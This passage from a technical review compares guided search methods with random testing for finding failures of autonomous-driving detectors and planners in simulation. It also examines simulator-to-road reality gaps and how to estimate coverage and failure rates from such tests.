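The largest reported gains over random testing come from *LAMBDA* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Its algorithm repeatedly splits the parameter space into better and worse parts, and gives each part a score that rises with the danger found there and falls with the density of tests. It then samples several high-scoring parts at once, so that it doesn't concentrate on one failure region and miss the others.

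On a mathematical function with two inputs and four separate target regions, LAMBDA needed about 1,500 samples to do as well as random search did with about 50,000, or 33 times as many. On a function with five inputs and five regions, LAMBDA had a budget of 50,000 samples. Wu and colleagues estimate that random search would need about 300 million to do as well, or 6,000 times as many.

They describe that level as 95% coverage, but what they measured is an F2 score of 0.95. After each search, a program draws a map of the target by linear interpolation between the samples. If $P$ is the share of the mapped region that is correct and $R$ the share of the true region that the map includes, then

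$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P+R}.$$

A map that includes the whole region but is wrong about a fifth of what it marks still scores 0.95.

Mapping the regions accurately takes far more random samples than finding them. By a rough calculation from the function's formula, each of the five regions fills between one and two millionths of the space, so about three million random samples would very likely hit all five. That is about sixty times LAMBDA's budget, compared with the headline figure of 6,000 times. A sixtyfold saving is still huge when each sample is a simulation, but most of the headline figure comes from requiring a detailed map and from drawing it with a method that needs many samples in each region.

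Some guided methods are also unreliable, which the average hides. TuRBO, a form of Bayesian optimisation that runs several local searches at once, averaged 0.89 on the same function. In its best run it found all five regions faster than LAMBDA, but in its worst it scored only 0.45 because several of its local searches had ended up in the same regions. A tester who runs a search only once on a detector with unknown failure regions can't tell how well the run went.

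LAMBDA's driving experiment was much more favorable to random testing. A simulated car followed another that braked hard, with a third vehicle approaching in the next lane. The tests varied the gap to the car ahead and the speed of the third vehicle, and a scene counted as critical if the time to collision dropped below half a second. LAMBDA reached an F2 of 0.96 after 5,000 tests, but random search also passed 0.9 within that budget. Wu and colleagues attributed this to the critical regions being large and almost connected. The budget was also large, at half the number of runs in the full grid they used as ground truth. The simulated car had perfect perception, so the experiment tested only its planner and controls.

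Guided search again outperformed random testing when there were four conditions and hazards were sparse. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025), a driving study that uses the same search, reports that a map drawn from random tests had an F2 score of only 0.029 because those tests had hit almost no hazardous points.

A Sobol sequence can improve on random testing by spreading the test points more evenly across the space. It takes little extra computation because it uses neither earlier test results nor a surrogate model. It did better than random search on the function with two inputs, but needed about as many samples on the function with five. Testers who compare a new search with random testing should also compare it with a Sobol sequence.

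### Sweeps, grids and random tests

Some studies compare the number of simulations guided search needs with that of a parameter sweep, which runs every combination on a grid, rather than with random testing. In *HiddenGems*, Petrov, Fang and colleagues (2022) searched for the boundary between passing and failing when a jaywalker crosses in front of an automated car. They needed a sixth as many simulations as a sweep. In a second case, a turn across traffic, they found and fixed a failure with 86% fewer simulations.

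A sweep is easy to beat because most of its runs fall far from the boundary, where neighbouring results agree. Random tests at the same density would waste as many runs, but a tester can stop them at any point and still have an even sample of the whole space.

The advantage of HiddenGems also depends on the number of conditions, because HiddenGems divides the space of conditions into cells and predicts a pass or a fail for each. A grid with 33 levels for each of two conditions has 1,089 cells, while a grid with only six levels for each of five conditions has 7,776.

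In *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Tu, Suo and colleagues (2023) tested a motion planner under five conditions in each of ten scenarios, with 1,000 tests per scenario. A test failed if the car came within a metre of another road user. Their method, GUARD, fits a Gaussian process without dividing the space into cells. It runs the first 200 tests where the Gaussian process is most uncertain and chooses the rest by the straddle rule, regularly re-estimating how quickly similarity decays.

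| Method | Share of failing conditions identified | Share of predicted passes that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD | 58.9% | 5.9% |
| Coarse grid | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| Pairwise combinations | 24.3% | 18.2% |
| HiddenGems | 14.8% | 16.0% |

Although HiddenGems is also a guided search, it identified fewer failures than the unguided grid. It classified only 73% of the space as either safe or unsafe, compared with 88% for the grid.

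The grid isn't quite random testing either. The researchers ran 1,000 of its 1,024 cells, chosen at random, which is close to a complete sweep at a coarse resolution of four levels per condition. GUARD chooses tests by their expected value and uses a Gaussian process to predict results for untested conditions, while the grid assumes one result for a whole cell. A tester can fit a Gaussian process to random tests too, so part of GUARD's lead may come from the model rather than from how it chooses tests. Even with 1,000 tests, ten times the budget a tester has at an hour per run, GUARD missed about four in ten failing conditions.

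### A score that leads to the failure

A guided search needs scores that get worse as the test conditions approach a failure. Suppose the detector fails in 1% of the space of conditions and passes with unusually poor scores in a further 9% surrounding it. Random testing needs 100 tests on average to find its first failure, while a guided search needs only about ten to reach the poor region and can then follow the scores. If scores don't worsen near the failure, for example because a reflection hides the pedestrian at one exact position, the search has nothing to follow until it hits the failure by chance. A guided search typically starts with about twenty tests chosen without guidance, and those have only an 18% chance of hitting a failure that occupies 1% of the space.

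The score must also measure the failure that the tester wants to find. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, ran a driving system called Pylot in CARLA and searched for collisions in which only one module had made errors. The search varied the weather and the movements of other road users. Its score rose as the car came closer to a collision and as the target module's errors grew relative to those of the other modules. Each method ran for three hours, with three random seeds, and these are the average numbers of collisions found over four scenarios:

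| Method | Perception at fault | Prediction at fault | Planning at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 7.7 | 23.3 | 34.0 |
| AVFuzzer | 13.0 | 25.3 | 29.3 |
| BehAVExplor | 18.3 | 19.3 | 34.3 |
| MoDitector | 55.3 | 75.3 | 71.7 |

AVFuzzer searches for collisions of any kind, and BehAVExplor rewards varied behaviour by the car. Both beat random testing at finding perception failures, but neither was clearly better at finding prediction or planning failures. MoDitector found 75.3 prediction failures, compared with 23.3 for random testing. Without the part of its score that targets a specific module, it found only 33, so most of its gain on prediction came from targeting that module.

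MoDitector found seven times as many collisions caused by perception errors as random testing did, and the attribution to perception seems sound. When Wang, Cheng and colleagues reran those collisions with the true positions of all objects in place of the detector's output, 89% of them no longer occurred. But they didn't measure how many different kinds of failure the collisions covered. MoDitector makes many of its new tests by adding small random changes to the tests with the highest scores, which could easily produce fifty versions of a few failures.

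A guided search can do no better than random testing. *DreamTest* (2026) tested learned control agents and counted only failures unlike those already found. On a parking task, random testing and a guided method called MDPFuzz both averaged 0.5 such failures. The study's own method used learned models of the environment as its surrogate, and its best searches found 10.2 with a single model and about 14 with an ensemble. No single search algorithm was best on every task.

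Direct comparisons on detectors and other image-based models are rarer. One comparison used distorted camera images, and SimpleDIRECT usually did more damage than random search with the same number of runs. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) tested a robot that refurbishes laptops by altering the input images of three vision models. Guided search caused failures in 26.3%, 23.3% and 10.4% of its tests, and random search in 9.9%, 6.4% and 1.5%. The ratio between the two rises from under three to about seven as failures become rarer, which fits the arithmetic. However, these figures measure only how often tests caused failures, and NSGA-II also did extremely well by that measure on the parking system.

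A whole car also fails less often than its detector. In a preliminary test by Wang, Cheng and colleagues, only 3% to 19% of perception errors, depending on their size, led to a failure of the driving system. Guidance can therefore help more in a search for collisions than in a search for missed pedestrians in the same scenes, if the score that guides the search helps at all to predict collisions.

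### The cost of a run

Osikowicz, McMinn and Xing (2026) say in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian optimization for simulation based autonomous driving systems testing* that a realistic driving simulation takes minutes, if not hours. Choosing the tests takes little time by comparison. In the LAMBDA experiments, ordinary Bayesian optimisation took over a minute to choose each batch of 50 tests once it had 2,000 results. That adds only about 10% to the testing time even when each simulation takes 12 seconds, as in the driving experiment.

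Waiting for results matters much more. With a hundred machines and one-hour runs, random testing completes 2,400 tests in a day, while a search that picks one test at a time completes 24. If 1% of conditions fail, the random tests will find about 24 failures, as many as the guided search could find if every one of its tests failed. Choosing tests in batches recovers much of this loss. But if the tester pays for each run and has no deadline, the comparison depends on the number of tests rather than the time they take.

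### Checking the surrogate first

An initial batch of tests can show whether guidance is likely to help. If 200 tests are available, the first 50 could follow a Sobol sequence. If many of them fail, more evenly spread tests will map the failures reasonably well. If none fail, the failure rate is probably below about 6%, by the formula for random tests, and finding any remaining failures will depend on whether the scores get worse as conditions approach a failure.

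To check that, the tester removes each of the 50 results in turn, predicts it from the other 49, and compares the errors with those from always guessing the average score. This takes seconds and no new simulations. If the surrogate predicts no better than the average, a search that relies on it will choose tests with little useful guidance, and the tester should keep to the Sobol sequence or look for a better score. A good result is less conclusive, because a surrogate can predict 50 ordinary passes well and still miss a narrow failure region that none of those tests came near.

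Some random tests are worth keeping in a guided search until the end, because the surrogate may be wrong. If every second test is random, the search needs at most twice as many tests as random testing to have the same chance of hitting any given region, however wrong the surrogate is. The random half also gives a fair estimate of how much of the parameter space makes the detector fail, as long as the tester leaves the guided results out of that estimate.

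## What if failures in the simulator do not occur on the road?

Random tests protect a guided search against a wrong surrogate, but not against a wrong simulator, because they run in the same simulator. A simulator is a proxy system, a cheaper stand-in for the target system, which here is the detector working with a real camera on a real road. It can be wrong about a scene in two ways:

- **False failure.** The detector misses a pedestrian in the simulator but would find the same pedestrian on the road.
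- **Missed failure.** The detector finds the pedestrian in the simulator but would miss them on the road.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, write that the gap between simulator and road causes false alarms and false confidence. False alarms lead engineers to repair faults in the simulator instead of the detector. False confidence is more dangerous because nobody looks for the fault.

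A guided search can make false failures more common. If the simulator draws dark clothing badly and the detector misses everyone who wears it, the search will find these failures and run more tests to map them. A coverage objective will then direct the search towards other kinds of failure, which may come from other drawing errors. The search can also miss real failures. If the simulated fog is too thin, the surrogate will predict that fog is harmless and the search will avoid it.

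### Counting both errors

Measuring the two errors requires running the same tests in the simulator and in reality. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) reports such a comparison for a small wheeled robot that follows a track using a camera and a neural network. The tests altered some pixels in the robot's camera images. The researchers tested each of 60 alterations twice in a simulator and compared the results with the physical robot's.

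| | Real robot left the track | Real robot stayed on it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated robot stayed on it | 28 | 31 |

When the simulator predicted a failure, the failure also occurred in the real world 95% of the time, but the simulator missed a third of the real failures. Some of those misses may be due to differences between the tracks, since the real track had tighter turns and left the robot less room to recover.

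The 95% also depends on how common real failures were, and the real robot failed in 86 of the 120 comparisons. If only 5% of conditions caused real failures and the simulator made both errors at the same rates, only about 29% of the failures it showed would be real. Testers looking for rare failures should expect many false ones, even from a simulator that did well in a comparison like this.

### Why rendered images are a problem for detectors

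A planner works from a list of objects, which a simulator can supply exactly. A detector works from the image, so its result can depend on the texture of a coat, the noise in the camera sensor or a reflection in a shop window. Test engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, said that a simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception.

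A detector trained on photographs may fail on a rendered pedestrian only because the rendering looks unlike its training images, which makes the failure a false one. A simulator can also miss real failures if it leaves out whatever confuses the detector on the road. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) gives an example from roadside laser scanners, with detectors trained in a digital twin, a virtual copy of a real place. On real recordings, two thirds of the confident pedestrian detections were on street clutter that the twin didn't contain. No search inside that twin could have found those false detections with any acquisition function.

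### How much detectors lose on simulated images

Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, measured the gap for three camera-based detectors trained on real images. They rebuilt recorded drives from two urban districts in South Korea inside a digital twin, replacing each vehicle with a similar model from a library. They ran the detectors on the original photographs, the simulator's images of the same scenes, and versions of the simulator's images that an image generator had repainted to look real. The figures are mAP in percent.

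| Detector | Photographs | Simulator images | Repainted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 52.2 | 24.8 | 32.0 |
| DETR3D | 53.4 | 30.8 | 37.0 |
| PETR | 60.4 | 31.1 | 35.5 |

The detectors lost between 42% and 53% of their mAP on the simulator's images. Part of this loss came from position errors in the rebuilt scenes rather than from their appearance. The corners of the simulated vehicles were 0.57 metres out on average, and Lim and colleagues scored the detections against the real positions. Repainting recovered 4 to 7 points without moving the vehicles, so appearance probably accounts for at least that much. The test covered only cars, buses and trucks, so it doesn't show how large the gap is for pedestrians.

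*Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026) trained a YOLO model on images from CARLA, the combination of detector and simulator that Li and colleagues tested. On real roadside images, the model's boxes had an average overlap of 0.54 with the true boxes, compared with 0.80 when the same model was trained on COCO, a large collection of photographs. The CARLA set had only 4,748 images, which may explain part of the difference. The result suggests that CARLA's images differ from photographs in ways that matter to this kind of detector, but it doesn't show how often a detector trained on photographs would fail in CARLA under conditions it would handle on the road.

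A tester can reduce the gap between simulator and road by keeping part of the test real. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) used a small-scale vehicle to compare pure simulation with mixed reality, which adds virtual elements to a physical test. On a similarity measure where identical images score 1, the simulated camera images scored 0.21 against real ones and the mixed-reality images scored 0.93. But with a real background, the tester can't control conditions such as the position of the sun.

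Another option is to train the detector on some rendered images so that it handles them better. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024) found that this brought detections on rendered driving scenes closer to detections on the real scenes. The car then has to use the retrained detector, because the tests no longer apply to the original.

### When two results agree

An average such as mAP can hide disagreements between the simulator and the road. If ten scenes fail only in the simulator and ten others fail only on the road, the two failure rates match even though the simulator is wrong about twenty scenes. A tester therefore has to compare results scene by scene.

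*Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (2024) proposes accepting a synthetic image if it raises the same safety concerns as the real one, even if some details differ. For example, a badly drawn pedestrian 200 metres ahead of a slow car would be acceptable, because failing to detect that pedestrian poses no danger.

A detector can give the same result on a real image and a synthetic version of the same scene for different reasons. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) looks for such cases in three other vision models, one that predicts a steering angle and two that mark out the road or its lanes. For each image, it searches for a small change to the pixels that would shift the model's output by a set amount. The pixels that change most form a map of where the model is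 sensitive. The paper then compares the maps for real images with those for synthetic versions of the same scenes from ten image generators.

A close match in output or appearance did not reliably indicate that the maps matched. This would limit how far a tester can extrapolate from a detector search. If a detector recognises a real car by its outline but a simulated one by its shadow, its results for the two may agree in bright sun but differ at dusk.

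### Checking passes as well as failures

Rerunning each failure in other simulators can help filter out false ones. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* treats a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three simulators it uses. This removes errors specific to one simulator, but it can also remove a real failure that only one simulator renders accurately. It doesn't help with failures that all three miss.

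Tests with a real vehicle are more convincing. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) used simulation to pick scenarios and then ran them with a real vehicle on a test track. A tester who does this has to include scenes that passed in the simulator, because rerunning only the failures can't reveal one that didn't occur in simulation.

Repeating a few simulator passes on the track can't rule out missed failures, though. If 20 randomly chosen simulator passes also pass on the track, up to about 14% of all simulator passes could still be missed failures, at 95% confidence. Even a small share matters because passes usually make up most of the parameter space. If the detector passes in 95% of simulated conditions and one in twenty of those would fail on the road, the missed failures cover 4.75% of the space, almost as much as the 5% found in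 simulation.

### Correcting the simulator's results

A tester can also use real results to decide what to test next. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, by Parashar, Luo and colleagues at MIT and NVIDIA, describes a search that runs a limited number of tests on the target system and uses plentiful proxy results to guide them.

The program first trains a surrogate on a few target tests. To judge a candidate $x$, it takes $n$ scenes from the neighbourhood of $x$, each with a predicted target score $\hat y_r$ and a measured proxy score $y_s$. It also takes proxy scores for $k$ more scenes nearby. The estimated target score at $x$ is

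$$\mu_{\text{CV}}(x) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat y_r^{\,i} - c\,y_s^{\,i}\big) + \frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k} c\,y_s^{\,j}, \qquad c = \frac{k}{k+n}\cdot\frac{\text{Cov}(Y_r, Y_s)}{\text{Var}(Y_s)}.$$

(The paper writes $\beta$ for $c$, but this $\beta$ is not the curiosity weight.) Statisticians call this method a control variate. It adjusts one average using a related quantity that is easier to measure.

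Suppose the surrogate predicts an average score of 0.55 for four dusk scenes. In the simulator, those four average 0.40, while 16 other nearby scenes average 0.50. The four scenes were therefore easier than nearby scenes on average, so the estimate should go up. If target scores rise one for one with proxy scores, $c$ is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.55 + 0.8 × (0.50 − 0.40) = 0.63.

If the simulator exaggerated every score by 0.2, both proxy averages would rise equally and the estimate would still be 0.63. An exaggeration in only some scenes doesn't cancel like this.

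How much the proxy helps depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the two sets of scores in the neighbourhood. With the best $c$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(Y_r)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{n+k}\,\rho^2\right).$$

With many extra proxy runs, a correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance, 0.5 removes 25%, and 0.15 removes only 2%.

As the paper acknowledges, the formula's estimate equals, on average, the surrogate's own prediction for the neighbourhood, so proxy data make the estimate less noisy but don't remove the surrogate's bias. The program could also reduce the noise by drawing more predictions from the surrogate, without any simulation. Experiments would have to show whether the proxy has any further benefit.

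### Information about which conditions are new

To keep the search from repeating itself, Parashar, Luo and colleagues add a mutual-information term. The program groups the conditions tested so far into clusters. For a candidate $x$, the variable $Z_x$ is the cluster it belongs to, or "new" if it belongs to none, and $R_x$ is 1 if testing $x$ would extend the range of conditions covered. The term is

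$$I(Z_x; R_x) = H(Z_x) - H(Z_x \mid R_x).$$

Ordinary expected information gain measures how much we would learn about the detector from a test's score. $Z_x$ and $R_x$ depend only on how far $x$ lies from earlier tests, not on any score, so the term measures how unfamiliar the conditions are. Because it doesn't use the surrogate's uncertainty, it works with any surrogate, including neural networks, which scale better than Gaussian processes to scenes described by hundreds of numbers.

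The term is largest at moderate distances from the tested conditions, although the paper presents it as rewarding conditions far from them. Information about $Z_x$ can't exceed the uncertainty about $Z_x$, which is small far from every cluster because the program assigns a probability close to 1 to $x$ being new. With a single cluster, the term is at most 0.53 bits at twice the cluster's typical radius, 0.09 bits at three times and 0.004 bits at four times. The search should therefore tend to expand outwards from conditions it has tested, and it may be slow to reach a separate failure region far away.

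The program applies the two terms one after the other instead of adding them. In each round, it keeps the candidates with the most information, discards those whose estimated score is below the failure threshold, and divides the rest into as many groups as the batch has tests. It then runs the most central candidate from each group on the target system.

### Results on real and virtual photographs

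The experiment closest to detector testing used real driving recordings (KITTI) as the target and synthetic copies of some of those drives (Virtual KITTI) as the proxy. The failure score measured how well the perception system covered the true vehicles in each scene. Parashar, Luo and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. "Failures" is the share of tests that scored at least 0.5, and "coverage" is the average distance between the failures found.

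| Version | Failures | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| Without grouping | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Without proxy data, same number of samples | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| Information term only | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| Without information term | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Without information term or grouping | 0.32 | 0.48 |

Searching with the information term alone spread the failures most widely but found fewer than half as many as the full method. Without that term, the search found up to a third more failures, but they were closer together. The full method seems a reasonable compromise for an engineer who wants to find separate weaknesses.

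Here, proxy data raised the share of failures from 0.14 to 0.24 with the same number of samples and almost the same coverage. The surrogate's recall, the share of real failures it recognised, rose from 0.18 to 0.49, so it still missed about half of them. More surrogate predictions didn't produce the same gain, so the proxy must have done more than reduce noise. The paper suggests that proxy results reflect differences between scenes that the description of the conditions leaves out.

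The table doesn't show how much the results varied between runs, and the differences for more severe failures (0.03 for the full method, 0.01 or 0.02 for the others) are too small to mean much. The coverage measure can also give a high score to two tight clusters that are far apart.

The data also suit the method unusually well. Virtual KITTI reproduces the real camera's path frame by frame, so a "real" test only requires running the perception system on the matching stored photograph. A tester who finds a failure in CARLA has no such photograph and may have to recreate the scene on a test track, using a dummy, on an evening with the right conditions.

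### When proxy data add little

On nuPlan, where the system under test was a planner, 32% of the full method's tests found failures, compared with 23% for random testing. The proxy contributed little to this improvement. It replayed recorded traffic without letting the planner's actions change what happened next, and the correlation in failure regions was only about 0.15. Without proxy data, the search found slightly more failures (35%), but coverage was slightly lower (0.95 against 0.98). For severe failures, coverage fell somewhat more, from 0.87 to 0.81.

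Both nuPlan systems were simulations, so the comparison involved no road tests. The study's only physical test used a four-legged robot, with 30 runs per search and two repetitions. On average, 20% of the method's runs produced severe failures, while the rival method, from Waymo, produced almost none. The simulated robot used different control software from the real one, so the two differed in more than physics.

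A tester can estimate the correlation between simulator and road results before relying on the simulator. Thirty paired tests, each running the same scene in both settings, are enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from zero most of the time, but not a correlation of 0.15. The tests should include scenes near the failure threshold, because results that match on easy scenes may still differ on which scenes cause failures.

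### Waymo's mix of cheap and expensive simulators

Waymo, which develops self-driving cars, designed the rival method, BAMS, for its planner. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which is meant to both find failures and estimate how often they happen. BAMS selects stretches of recorded driving and runs each in either a full simulator or one that needs less computation, which might, for example, use traffic that doesn't react to the car.

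A Gaussian process models the full simulator's score, and a separate one models the cheap simulator's error. Running similar scenes in both therefore teaches the program where the cheap simulator is wrong. If $p(x)$ is the predicted chance of failure in scene $x$, the program's uncertainty about that scene is

$$h(x) = p(x)\big(1 - p(x)\big),$$

which is 0.25 for a coin toss and zero when the result is certain. BAMS picks the test that is expected to reduce the average of $h$ over all the recorded scenes the most, per unit of cost. Suppose a full simulation costs 1 and would reduce this average by 0.010, while a cheap one costs 0.1 and would reduce it by 0.004. The cheap run achieves four times as much for the money, so the program chooses it.

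BAMS averages over recorded scenes, so common situations count more than rare ones. This lets it estimate a failure rate, which an ordinary coverage search can't do. In experiments on 44,911 stretches of driving, BAMS found ten times as many problems as either random sampling or importance sampling, which draws more often from scenes likely to fail. The variance of its estimated failure rate was six times smaller than with importance sampling and 15 times smaller than with random sampling, which would need about 15 times as many runs to match that precision.

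These results concern the planner. The simulations start from the recorded positions of road users and predict their movements, so they don't test whether a camera-based detector would have detected those road users. The failure rate also applies to the full simulator, and the method doesn't correct that simulator's errors.

### Predicting when two simulators will agree

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) makes the same choice more simply. It runs a sample of scenes in both a fast simulator and a detailed one, then trains a classifier to predict whether the two will agree on pass or fail. During the search, a scene goes to the fast simulator if the predicted chance of agreement is above 80%, and otherwise to the detailed one. A genetic algorithm uses the results to create new scenes.

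The tests covered two driving systems, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX. Autoware Mini is a complete system. In the detailed simulator, CARLA, it had to detect obstacles from simulated laser scans, but its fast simulator skipped detection by supplying their true positions. FrenetiX is a motion planner, so its tests didn't involve a detector. The fast simulators took between a quarter and just over half as long per test.

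The simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenes for Autoware and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but mostly because the driving system passed in both. It failed in both in only 1.7% of all scenes. The search results below show that the agreement rates are a poor guide to failures. Each result is the average number of failures per search that also occurred in the detailed simulator.

| Scene | Fast only | Detailed only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
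|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing (Autoware) | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Car cutting in (Autoware) | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Highway lane change (FrenetiX) | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

In the cut-in scene, six searches with the fast simulator ran about 3,700 tests and found no failure that also occurred in CARLA. SimFusion found the most failures in every scene, with 31% fewer detailed simulations than the search that used only the detailed simulator.

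Much of this gain seems to come simply from using both simulators. When Sorokin and colleagues replaced the classifier with a random choice between the two, SimFusion beat this version by only 17% for Autoware and 22% for FrenetiX. By those figures, a random mix would achieve about 70% of SimFusion's gain over the detailed simulator alone. The classifier also needs paired runs for training, which took 7.4 hours for Autoware, more than twice as long as a single search. Training the classifier is therefore worthwhile only if the tester uses it repeatedly.

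SimFusion's failures covered more of the known types than any rival's, including 94% in the pedestrian scene, compared with 60% for the detailed simulator alone. In that scene they were spread less evenly across the types than any rival's, so many were probably near-repeats. In the other two scenes they were spread slightly more evenly than any rival's. The method also missed failures. Sorokin and colleagues reran in the detailed simulator a sample of scenes that had passed in the fast one, and 20% failed in the pedestrian scene and 16% for FrenetiX.

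"Missed" here means missed relative to CARLA or another detailed simulator, and a failure counted as confirmed even if it would never happen on a road. To adapt SimFusion to a camera-based detector, a tester would also need a different fast simulator, because one that supplies the true positions of objects bypasses the detector. Rendering fewer frames or smaller images might work, but the tester would still have to check the detailed images against photographs.

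## What do the failures found say about the vehicle's safety?

Even a failure that occurs on the road as well as in the simulator says little by itself about how safe the vehicle is. After a coverage search, a tester might want to make any of these claims:

- **These failures exist.** For example, the detector misses a pedestrian 30 metres away with the sun at 5°.
- **The search has found most of the failure region.** For example, 90% of the failing conditions lie within $\delta$ of a failure the search found.
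- **The vehicle fails this often.** For example, it fails to brake for a pedestrian once in a million kilometres.

A coverage search directly supports only the claim that the failures exist. One repeatable run is enough to prove that a failure exists, at least in the simulator, no matter how the tester chose the conditions. To say what share of the failure region the search found, the tester has to know something about the failures it missed. Estimating a failure rate also requires knowing how often cars meet each condition.

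### How much of the region has the search found?

Like coverage recall, this share is measurable only on a benchmark, so a tester with an unfamiliar detector has to estimate it from the surrogate. If $C$ is the set of conditions within $\delta$ of a failure already found, the estimate is

$$\hat R = \frac{\int_{C} \Pr\big(f(x)\in S \mid \mathcal{D}\big)\,dx}{\int_{\mathcal{X}} \Pr\big(f(x)\in S \mid \mathcal{D}\big)\,dx}.$$

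The estimated share of failures that lie inside $C$ is least reliable when the search has missed a large failure region. Suppose the surrogate predicts failures in 5% of the parameter space, with 4% inside $C$ and 1% outside. The estimated share is then 80%. If the detector also fails in another 3% of the space, outside $C$, where the surrogate wrongly predicts passes, the true share is only 4/8, or 50%.

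Random tests can check the estimate without relying on the surrogate. The tester draws conditions at random, keeps the results out of the search, and counts how many of the random failures lie within $\delta$ of a failure the search found. If all of ten random failures do, the search has covered at least 74% of the failure region, at 95% confidence. To show 95% coverage at the same confidence, all of 59 random failures must lie within $\delta$. If the detector fails in 5% of the space, finding 59 failures takes about 1,200 random tests, far more than the search used.

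The boundary-tracing study from November 2026, *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, shows what a search can miss. Its controller had to spin a reversing car through 180°. The researchers varied six conditions, including the weather and the speed at which the car starts to turn, and ran all 1,152 combinations in CARLA. Only 195 trials were accepted, meaning that the car turned to within 10° of 180° and had stopped spinning and sliding by the end.

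They then replayed their adaptive search on the stored results. It used 631 combinations, or 54.8% of the grid, and found 181 of the 195 accepted trials, or 92.8%. It missed the other 14, which made up two small, isolated safe regions. By then it had tested every level of every condition, so a coverage index that counts tested levels was at 100%. The researchers could measure the 92.8% only because they had run the whole grid.

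This study tested a controller on an empty road, with no detector involved, and its search missed small safe regions among the failures. The search started from the corners of the grid and followed the boundaries it found, so it could reach an isolated region only if one of its few interior tests landed there. A search like this can miss a small failure region among passes for the same reason. ECI chooses tests differently, but it can also miss an isolated failure region if its surrogate predicts that the region is safe.

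### Why chosen tests don't give a failure rate

If $n$ independent random tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, or 1% after 300 tests. This bound applies to the road only if the tester draws the tests at random from the conditions that cars meet there.

In the stunt study, a search chose the tests, so they were not a random sample. One of the regions it missed lay in a block of 96 combinations that shared the same two control settings. The search tested 36 of them, and the controller failed every time. If those 36 had been chosen at random, the tester could have concluded that at most about 8% of the block was safe. In fact, 12 combinations, or 12.5%, were safe. A random sample of 36 would have missed all 12 only about 0.2% of the time. The search missed them because it had concentrated its tests in other parts of the block.

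A search for failures usually has the opposite bias and makes the detector seem worse than it is. Statisticians can correct for this by giving less weight to over-represented conditions if they know the probability with which each test was chosen. But when a search always runs the candidate with the highest score, every other test has zero probability of being chosen, given the earlier results, and no weighting can recover what those tests would have shown.

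Random tests spread evenly over the parameter space are easier to convert into a failure rate on the road. If no condition is more than $M$ times as common on the road as in the tests, the failure rate on the road is at most $M$ times the share of the space that fails. With 300 tests, no failures and $M = 5$, the bound is 5% instead of 1%. Finding $M$ requires traffic data.

The choice of test conditions can greatly change the result. The stunt controller had a reported success rate of 90.11% under the conditions used to develop it, but its acceptance rate across the full grid was only 16.9%. In a quarter of the grid, the manoeuvre began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road, probably while the suspension was still settling, and the controller failed every time. Without those trials, the acceptance rate is 22.6%. None of these figures is a success rate for real driving,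 because nobody weighted the conditions by how often a car would meet them.

### From detector errors to crash risk

A crash rate also depends on what the car does after the detector makes a mistake. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) estimates the crash rate with a perception error model, a small statistical model that predicts how likely the real detector is to miss an object in a given situation. The simulator supplies details of the situation, such as the distance to a car ahead and how much of it is hidden. The model then uses the predicted probability to randomly mark the car as detected or missed, so the simulator doesn't have to produce realistic images.

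The model is based on the results of a YOLO detector on 37,498 labelled objects in the KITTI photographs. Crashes were extremely rare. If a detector misses 1% of frames independently and a crash takes 20 misses in a row, the probability of a crash is $0.01^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$, which is far too low for ordinary simulation to produce one.

Importance sampling gets around this by making misses more common in the simulation and then correcting for it. Let $p$ be the probability of each detection or miss under the error model, and $q$ its probability in the altered simulation. With $N$ runs, the estimated crash probability is

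$$\hat\mu = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{\text{run } i \text{ crashes}\}\ \prod_t \frac{p(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{q(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})},$$

where $s_{i,t}$ is the situation in frame $t$ of run $i$, and $a_{i,t}$ records whether the detector saw the object.

Suppose a crash requires three misses in three frames and the detector misses 1% of frames. Ordinary simulation would need about a million runs to produce one crash. If the detector misses half the frames in the altered simulation, one run in eight ends in a crash. Each crash gets a weight of $(0.01/0.5)^3$, or 0.000008. Multiplying that weight by the one-in-eight crash rate gives 0.000001, the true probability of a crash.

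Choosing $q$ is difficult when a run has many frames, so Innes and Ramamoorthy let the program learn it in ten stages of 100 simulations. After each stage, the program adjusted $q$ to make the most dangerous runs more likely, while still favouring runs that were plausible under the error model. In the resulting simulation, the detector worked almost normally at safe distances and missed more often when the cars were close enough for a miss to cause a crash.

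They tested the method in CARLA with a car following another at 70 km/h, 15 metres behind, until the car in front braked.

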